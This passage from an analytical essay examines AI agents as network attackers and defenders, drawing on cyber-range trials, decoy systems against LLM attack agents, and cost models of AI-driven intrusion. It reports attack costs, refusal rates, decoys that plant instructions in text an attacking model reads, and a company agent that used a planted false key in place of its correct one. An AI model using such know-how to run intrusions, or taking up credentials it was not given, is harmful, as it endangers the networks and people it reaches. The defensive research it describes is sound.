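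The paper's headline claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range omits the paper's weaker results, in which the defender guarded one machine and the attacker still took 60 to 70% of the flags. The 55% figure seems to come from one of the CYBER RANGES networks, where the attacker took six machines instead of eleven.

### Fast detection and a lost network

That network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The other CYBER RANGES network imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines in total. The researchers tested Claude and a smaller model, alias2-mini, as defenders on both networks and gave each a 30-minute head start.

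| Network | Defender | First detection | Machines taken | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | – | 11 of 13 found | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | – | 16 | About 48 h, over several sessions |
| Two organisations | Claude | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
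| Two organisations | alias2-mini | Never | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after 20 minutes and Claude after two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, but it is six times faster. alias2-mini also blocked some suspicious connections and removed malware from an earlier intrusion. None of this protected the network, because alias2-mini didn't change any passwords. The attacker found an administrator's password in the monitoring records and had copied the whole domain's password data after 1 hour 44 minutes.

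Around the fourth hour, alias2-mini changed the login settings on its own machine and locked itself out, which ended the defence. The attacker had already taken control of the domain. As at the British Library, early detection achieved little because the attack was not contained.

Claude detected the attacker later but had changed every domain password, which roughly tripled the length of the attack. However, it left the default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs had recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker read one of the new passwords in those logs and took over the domain.

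Detection tools and defender agents add to the attack surface, so their owners have to harden them too. In one trial, the attacker and defender agents shared a management machine, and the attacker found the defender's instructions there, which included administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

### Separating hardening from detection

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has no run in which a defender only hardened the network beforehand or only responded to the attack. The two-organisation network gives the best indication of each method's separate effect. Claude used its head start to remove malware and add 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, so both methods appear to have succeeded.

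But alias2-mini lost no machines on that network either, even though it never detected the attacker. It had put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. This run was close to a test with no defender, so those protections may also explain much of Claude's result.

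The difference in attack length also exaggerates the defenders' effect. Without defenders, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take 16 machines, while the defended runs ended in under seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took only three machines. A fairer comparison for the small model's run is therefore three machines against none.

The results suggest that most of the protection came from hardening, but the evidence is limited because the paper gives only one result for each combination of network, placement and defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that single runs aren't enough. Detection was probably also easier than it would be against a careful intruder, since the attacker set off thousands of alerts despite being told to be stealthy.

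### Defence agents and commercial EDR

Those defenders used open-source security tools that follow rules set by their operators. Commercial EDR increasingly makes its own decisions, and Prinos and Brush (2026) argue in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that tests without it are a poor guide to practice. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool they used.

One study ran 20 attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. Between attacks, a defence agent studied the results and chose which of the product's protective rules to switch on. The study tested two such agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other a small security model from Cisco. In six of eight trials, the agents settled on the same three measures.

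In the 16 attacks that followed a rule change, the rules the agents had chosen made 51 of the recorded blocks, about 1%, while the product's own automation made about 4,700. The rules' true share may be higher, because the product reports each rule at most once an hour for each process. But one of the main rules, meant to stop password theft, mostly reacted to ordinary Windows activity rather than to the attacker.

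The automation also varied from day to day. The number of blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two attacks run two days apart on the same network with the same settings. In some early trials, the product disrupted the attack so thoroughly that the researchers had almost nothing to measure. Old alerts had raised the machines' risk scores and made the product more aggressive, so the researchers began clearing them between runs. A researcher who looked only at the total number of blocks could easily attribute the product's blocks to a defence agent.

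Hardening also has to go more slowly at a real company than on a test range. The central agent hardened the MHBench networks in minutes because there was no business to disrupt. Microsoft advises customers to run each new rule for 30 days without blocking anything, so that they can find and exclude harmless programs that the rule would block. A company that follows this advice has to start hardening well before an attack.

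### When the defender does more damage than the attacker

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, accounted for the harm caused by disruption. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on a network of 37 machines, some with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. The attacker and defenders were automated but did not use language models. Two of the defenders learned their policies by trial and error in a simulator.

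A defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. Each machine had one cost for every moment the attacker controlled it and another for every moment the defender kept it offline. These were the average costs with staff present and an attacker that explored widely:

| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
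| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy trained with false and missed alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The first learned policy intervened most readily. It reduced the damage from the attack by 83%, but disabled so many machines that doing nothing would have led to less total harm. The policy trained with faulty alerts waited more often and let the attacker do more damage, but the total harm was still lower.

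The people did best because they recognised false alarms. Only five took part, and two of them faced this attacker, so the size of their lead is uncertain. The attacker also needed about two hours to reach its goals, and the people would have had much less time to think against the PaperCut agents.

The other attacker configuration went straight for one target and compromised fewer valuable machines. With staff present, doing nothing then cost 2,883, slightly less than the human defenders' 2,956 and about half the best automated defender's 5,812. That automated defender would be worth using only if attack damage counted about 3.4 times as much relative to downtime. The ranking therefore depends on how an organisation weighs damage against downtime. A hospital might be more concerned about downtime, and a law firm about stolen documents.

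### What decoys add

A decoy is a false server, file or password that nobody needs for legitimate work. It changes what an intruder sees by placing false systems among the real ones. It also produces unusually reliable alerts, since anyone who uses it is probably attacking or exploring.

Reliable alerts would ease the main difficulty with automatic shutdowns. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 machines, a detector raised about 3,650 false alarms for each real intrusion. Suppose the company also has a decoy that employees touch by mistake once a year, and that the year's only intruder touches it too. Half of the decoy's alerts would then be real, which is above the one-in-three threshold for automatically disconnecting even the payment system.

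Researchers tested decoys on people before trying them on AI. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) cite research in which deception made human attackers about 22% less likely, on average, to identify a real security risk.

In 2025 Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky adapted the idea to language models in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They disguised real assets, planted false ones and added traps that exploit weaknesses in how models process text. They reported complete success in protecting eleven machines taken from hacking contests. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the attackers in such tests had no special means of recognising deception.

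Two systems from 2026 put decoys beside real web applications. *AgentSnare* (2026) creates false files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has done so far. In a test on 15 tasks drawn at random from the 40 in CVE-Bench, a collection of real web flaws, no agent exploited a real target in three attempts at each task. AgentTrap, which puts false pages beside the vulnerable one, reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both systems leave the real application open, so they work only as long as the agent attacks the decoy instead.

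### Moving an attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI defender reads an application's source code in advance, predicts where attackers will probe and plans decoys. When a visitor uses a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Planning cost about $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

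The attackers in this test were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework running on a DeepSeek model. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real targets compromised, no defence | With decoys and a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

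The results on the new tasks are the strongest evidence, because the researchers had developed the defence on the other 40. They ran each task only once per defence, so they may have missed rarer failures.

In 26 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the exploit still worked, but on the copy, and the real application stayed intact. The defence therefore depends on identifying the attacker before a working exploit reaches the real system. On the CVE-Bench tasks, it did so after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. The predictions covered the actual flaw in only 22 of 39 plans, but the attackers revealed themselves elsewhere first.

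This speed comes from detection as much as from deception. Roh and colleagues didn't test simply blocking visitors on the same evidence, which might have protected the application just as well. The copy may have other advantages, such as keeping the attacker busy while investigators watch.

The test also made the attacker easier to identify than it would be on the internet. The attacker had its own connection, so the system could always identify its requests. A simulated legitimate visitor never ended up on the copy, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files. A real customer misclassified as an attacker would be stuck on a false version of the site.

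### Decoys on top of hardening

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) did separate hardening from deception, though on a much smaller scale. The target was an imitation records service that leaked a real access key. In an initial trial with one run of each version, a small language model ignored all the decoys beside the leak, took the real key and exported the records in six requests, so it had no reason to explore further.

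Ghifiardi then changed the leak itself and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, false key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, and the decoy let the service identify and cut off nearly every attacker. The experiment couldn't have shown the decoy preventing more thefts, because closing the service's only planted weakness left none to prevent. On a real network with other weaknesses, cutting off an attacker early could stop a later theft.

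A separate test measured how quickly an alert can lead to containment. When a scripted attacker logged in to a decoy server, the service revoked its access and refused its next request within 303 milliseconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. In Schwartau's terms, this cuts reaction time to almost nothing, so most of the remaining delay is the wait for the intruder to touch a decoy. In another test, three AI agents used the false key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, compared with five minutes for the fastest PaperCut takeover.

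The assumption that only intruders touch decoys is weaker when a company uses its own AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the false one, chose it instead and lost its access. If a company's own agents made ten such mistakes a year and one intruder also used a decoy, only one alert in eleven would come from an intruder. In the earlier example, that would still justify isolating a laptop, but not the payment system. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block used in the tests.

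### Agents that recognise decoys

Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report that the agent built for *Rouxii* correctly identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% when it did not. They add that developers increasingly train models to resist instructions planted in the text they read, which weakens traps that depend on such instructions.

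Suspicion doesn't always protect an attacking agent from decoys. Roh and colleagues told both AI attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts. ARTEX still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, its report called something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the defence still kept it out of most of the applications it could otherwise have broken into. An agent can reject a false password and still reveal itself by probing the page that contained it.

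The 97% figure applies to open-source decoys, which attackers can download and study in advance. Decoys designed for one application may be harder to recognise, but Roh and colleagues haven't tested theirs against an agent equipped to look for them. An overcautious agent would also avoid some real systems that resemble decoys, which would help the defender even if the agent triggered no alert.

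## Who gains when attack labour becomes cheap

Decoys waste an attacker's effort, which matters less when a model supplies that effort for a few dollars. For criminals who attack for money, the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost, according to *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016). The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. The price of labour therefore affects which targets these criminals attack.

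If an attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p and then brings in V, it pays when

pV > C, or V > C / p

Suppose the chance of success is 5% and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $5,000 to $100:

| Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Attack pays if the target is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| $100 | 5% | $2,000 |
| $100 | 2.5% | $4,000 |
| $100 | 0.5% | $20,000 |
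| $100 | 0% | No amount is enough |

A defence that halves the chance of success raises the minimum from $2,000 to $4,000, and a tenfold cut raises it to $20,000. Restoring the old minimum of $100,000 would require cutting the chance of success fiftyfold, to 0.1%, because the cost fell fiftyfold.

If a defence lowers an attack's chance of success by a fixed factor, cutting the attacker's costs by the same factor cancels the defence's effect. Detection usually works this way, and so does hardening that makes a break-in difficult but still possible. Removing a route remains effective however cheap attacks become, because no attempt through that route can succeed.

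But attackers can switch to another route. Suppose they can also try voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up a login, at $300 a call with a 3% chance of success. These calls are profitable only against targets worth more than $10,000. If the company closes the $100 route, the minimum target value therefore rises from $2,000 to only $10,000. If AI-generated voices then cut the cost of a call to $30, the minimum falls to $1,000, whether or not the company closed the $100 route.

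A company can offset some of the attackers' gain by combining partial defences. In Lohn's model of blocking defences, the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of independent layers. If each layer fails 43% of the time, five more layers are enough to offset fifty times as many attempts. The benefit shrinks if the layers share a weakness.

### Why most people used to escape attack

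Most internet users come to no obvious harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions and security advice often assumes that an attacker will find a person's weakest point. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit across all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. An attack can therefore lose money overall even if it would work on many profitable victims.

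Herley distinguishes attacks whose total cost hardly rises with the number of victims, such as mass phishing emails, from attacks that require work on each victim. The second kind are worthwhile only against unusually valuable targets, which are rare. His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who tailors each attack ignores nearly everyone.

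Attackers also have to recognise the valuable targets. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks. To reach that rate, the attacker has to find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among those without it.

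Cheap labour makes this selection much easier. If the cost of an attack falls fiftyfold, one success in 1,000 is enough. The ratio required by Herley's formula then drops from 500 to 10, so an attacker could make money with a test less accurate than a mammogram.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that with language models, attackers no longer have to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few with care. They tested part of the argument on 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, which would rarely be worth a person's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw.

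In that test, people still had to check every report, and the model could not write working exploits. By August 2026, the PaperCut agents could write them in an afternoon. The adaptive worm built by Guan and colleagues runs on stolen processors, so each additional victim costs its operator nothing.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts far more attacks once AI relieves criminals' shortage of skilled operators. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) address the objection that criminals may avoid AI agents because they are expensive and often fail. They reply that criminals adopted phishing kits and other automation while these were still unreliable. The AI-run break-ins of 2026 support their view that criminals would adopt agents, but don't yet show how widely.

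### What an AI attempt costs

Published prices come mostly from tests. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured the cost of solving Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. AISI has published costs for its own cyber tests, in which models could process up to 50 million tokens. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, relays a cost figure from an AISI paper for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network.

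| Test | Model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | GPT-5.5 | $1.16 per puzzle solved | 94% solved |
| Cybench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $1.45 per puzzle solved | 86% solved |
| AISI, 50 million tokens | Not specified | About $10 per run, at most $60 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $80 for the best run | 22 of 32 steps in about 10 hours |

A much higher figure of $12,500 per Claude Mythos Preview attempt on The Last Ones circulated in the spring. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this was an upper limit, because it priced every token as text the model writes, although text the model reads costs a fifth as much. AISI later put a full-length run with a Claude Opus 4 model at roughly $85.

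Bowley says Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which suggests about $400 a run if the two models use tokens in similar ways. A complete takeover would then have cost about $1,300 on average in April, when Mythos succeeded in three runs in ten, and about $700 in May, when it succeeded in six in ten.

These averages are the C / p of the profit condition. They suggest that taking over an undefended network of this kind is profitable if it is worth more than about a thousand dollars to the attacker. A real attack would cost more, because the models began with access to the network and nobody tried to stop them. The averages also leave out the operator's time, failed searches for targets and the work of collecting money.

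Extra spending helps attackers less and less on hard tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the price of tokens fell fiftyfold, an attacker could buy fifty times as many for the same money, which is between five and six doublings. If each doubling added five points, the attacker's chance of success would rise by about 28 points, a large gain but far less than fiftyfold. An attacker may therefore earn more from many cheap attempts on different targets than from one expensive attempt on a difficult target.

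Attacks can stay cheap even when commercial models have safeguards. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused none and solved most of the puzzles for little more than a dollar each.

### What the defender pays

Closing a service is a one-time expense. Its users lose whatever convenience it gave them, and someone has to check occasionally that it is still closed. None of this increases when attackers make more attempts.

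Detection is a continuing expense. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time posts, because a week has 168 hours and each analyst works about 40 of them. The work also grows with the number of alerts. Suppose an analyst costs $110,000 a year and investigates 25 alerts in each of 220 shifts. Each alert then costs $20 to investigate, so an attempt that costs the attacker $10 and triggers one alert costs the defender twice as much, even if it fails.

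AI can reduce that bill. Kassianik and colleagues also gave models 31 questions about two simulated attacks, which the models had to answer by searching security records. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the points for about $29, excluding the cost of the system that stores the records and of any analyst's time spent checking the answers. The scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the questions had been public for years and some models could answer many of them without looking at the evidence.

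More spending helped the investigators less than it helped the attackers. Raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its success on the hacking puzzles from 76% to 86%. Doubling its limit on the investigation, from $2.10 to $4.20, increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, though it made about 500 more searches and other tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that good investigation depends more on choosing the right searches than on reasoning for longer. These results come from one model on two very different tests, but they suggest that a defender can't simply outspend an attacker on AI analysis.

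Detection also benefits from scale, because one team can watch many routes into a company, including some the company didn't know it had, whereas each closure deals with only one service. Herley adds that attacks on large numbers of people are hard to hide and put defenders on alert. If the first victims of a mass attack share what they find, later victims can use it without repeating the investigation.

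### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland calculated how much an organisation should spend to protect a set of information. It should keep spending as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. They analysed two broad kinds of return on security spending, and in both the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without that spending.

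A company with a 10% chance each year of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so by this rule it should spend at most about $74,000. If cheaper attacks double the chance of a loss, the ceiling doubles to about $147,000. The best amount may be well below the ceiling, and the ceiling can be higher under other assumptions about how spending reduces risk.

Gordon and Loeb also found that it isn't always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable systems, because some are too expensive to protect. Their model doesn't include the option of shutting such a system down. Shutting down an old server that few people use may cost less than protecting it or accepting the risk.

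The attackers in Gordon and Loeb's model don't react to the defender's spending. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* adds that reaction, though its subject is narrower: attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Here the defender chooses how fast to find flaws, m, and how fast to repair the system after a successful attack, μ. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend, and gives up if

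mμ ≥ vr / c

where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time the attack keeps working, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw, and c is what that effort costs. Halving the cost doubles the protection needed to deter the attacker. If AI also doubles the speed at which attackers find flaws, the defender needs four times as much.

In the numerical example, m and μ both start at 1:

| Cost of attack effort, c | mμ needed for deterrence | Best extra spending | Chance of compromise |
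|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None | 0% |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | Finding flaws and repair | 0% |
| 0.25 | 16 | Finding flaws and repair | 58% |
| 0.125 | 32 | Repair only | 73% |

When attacks are fairly expensive, defenders can afford to deter them. As attacks become cheaper, defenders do better to accept that many will succeed and to end each compromise sooner. This is a serious argument for spending on response, but it assumes that harm grows with the length of the compromise. Faster repair helps much less if the attacker copies everything valuable in the first few minutes.

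The model also doesn't include anything like closing a service. The defender can find flaws sooner but can't remove the part of the system that contains them. The model's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how cheap real attacks would have to become before deterrence stopped being worthwhile.

### Why access is not yet money

Cheaper break-ins help criminals little if they can't turn them into money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the money and forward it by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so theft is limited more by the supply of mules than by the supply of stolen passwords. At the time, access to a thousand infected computers sold to criminals for $100 to $180, or 10 to 18 cents each, so an infection attempt with a 5% chance of success had to cost less than a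 cent to be profitable.

Those prices are old and mostly concern home computers. Access to a company's network can be worth far more, particularly to an extortion gang. But somebody still has to negotiate with the victim, collect the payment and launder it. If a gang can handle 20 negotiations a month, breaking into 440 organisations mainly lets it pick better victims for those 20. That could be one reason the PaperCut attacker took full control of only 12 of its 440 victims.

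AI can take over some of this work too. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from Enron, the failed energy company, for passwords and other valuable information. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool. They cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so the extra expense was worthwhile only if each additional password was worth more than about 40 cents. Attackers who can sort stolen data cheaply can also better judge which victims to pursue.

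Spies and saboteurs don't need to make money, so difficulties with payment don't restrain them. But they have limited staff, and cheap AI labour lets those staff attack more targets.

### Whether the same labour helps defenders as much

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that whether AI favours attack or defence is not predetermined and varies from tool to tool. Defenders can buy the same models as attackers, and AISI's cheap search of its own research platform showed how useful those models can be for defence. A software maker that fixes a flaw can also protect all its customers at once.

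However, unreliable labour suits attackers better than defenders. As Carlini and colleagues observe, if 10% of attempts fail because a model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. A defender whose model wrongly dismisses 10% of real attacks, or breaks a payment system while repairing it, may lose much more. Lohn's 2025 paper lists defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages. It also lists advantages for defenders, who outnumber attackers and can make them get through several defences.

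Garfinkel and Dafoe consider what happens when both sides invest more. In their model, software has N flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and removes D. As long as neither has found them all, the number that only the attacker knows is on average

A × (1 − D / N)

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The table gives the result for software with 100 flaws and for software with 50, where effort is the number of flaws each side would find if there were enough to find:

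| Effort on each side | Attacker's usable flaws, N = 100 | Attacker's usable flaws, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

The paper doesn't use a smaller N to represent a smaller attack surface, but doing so shows how closing services and searching for flaws can reinforce each other. At low effort, halving the number of flaws leaves the attacker with eight to exploit instead of nine. At an effort of 50, it leaves none instead of 25, because the defender can now find every flaw. This assumes that the same effort finds as many flaws in a smaller system. If it found fewer, closing services would help more at low effort and less at high effort.

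AI could move software towards the favourable end of the table, particularly if attackers and defenders use similar models that find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expect it to favour defenders decisively if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. In their analysis, the defender removes every flaw it finds, but real teams also need enough patching capacity to keep their backlog from growing. A large software maker may reach that point years before a school that still runs an unpatched print server, while the school's attackers can use the better models immediately.
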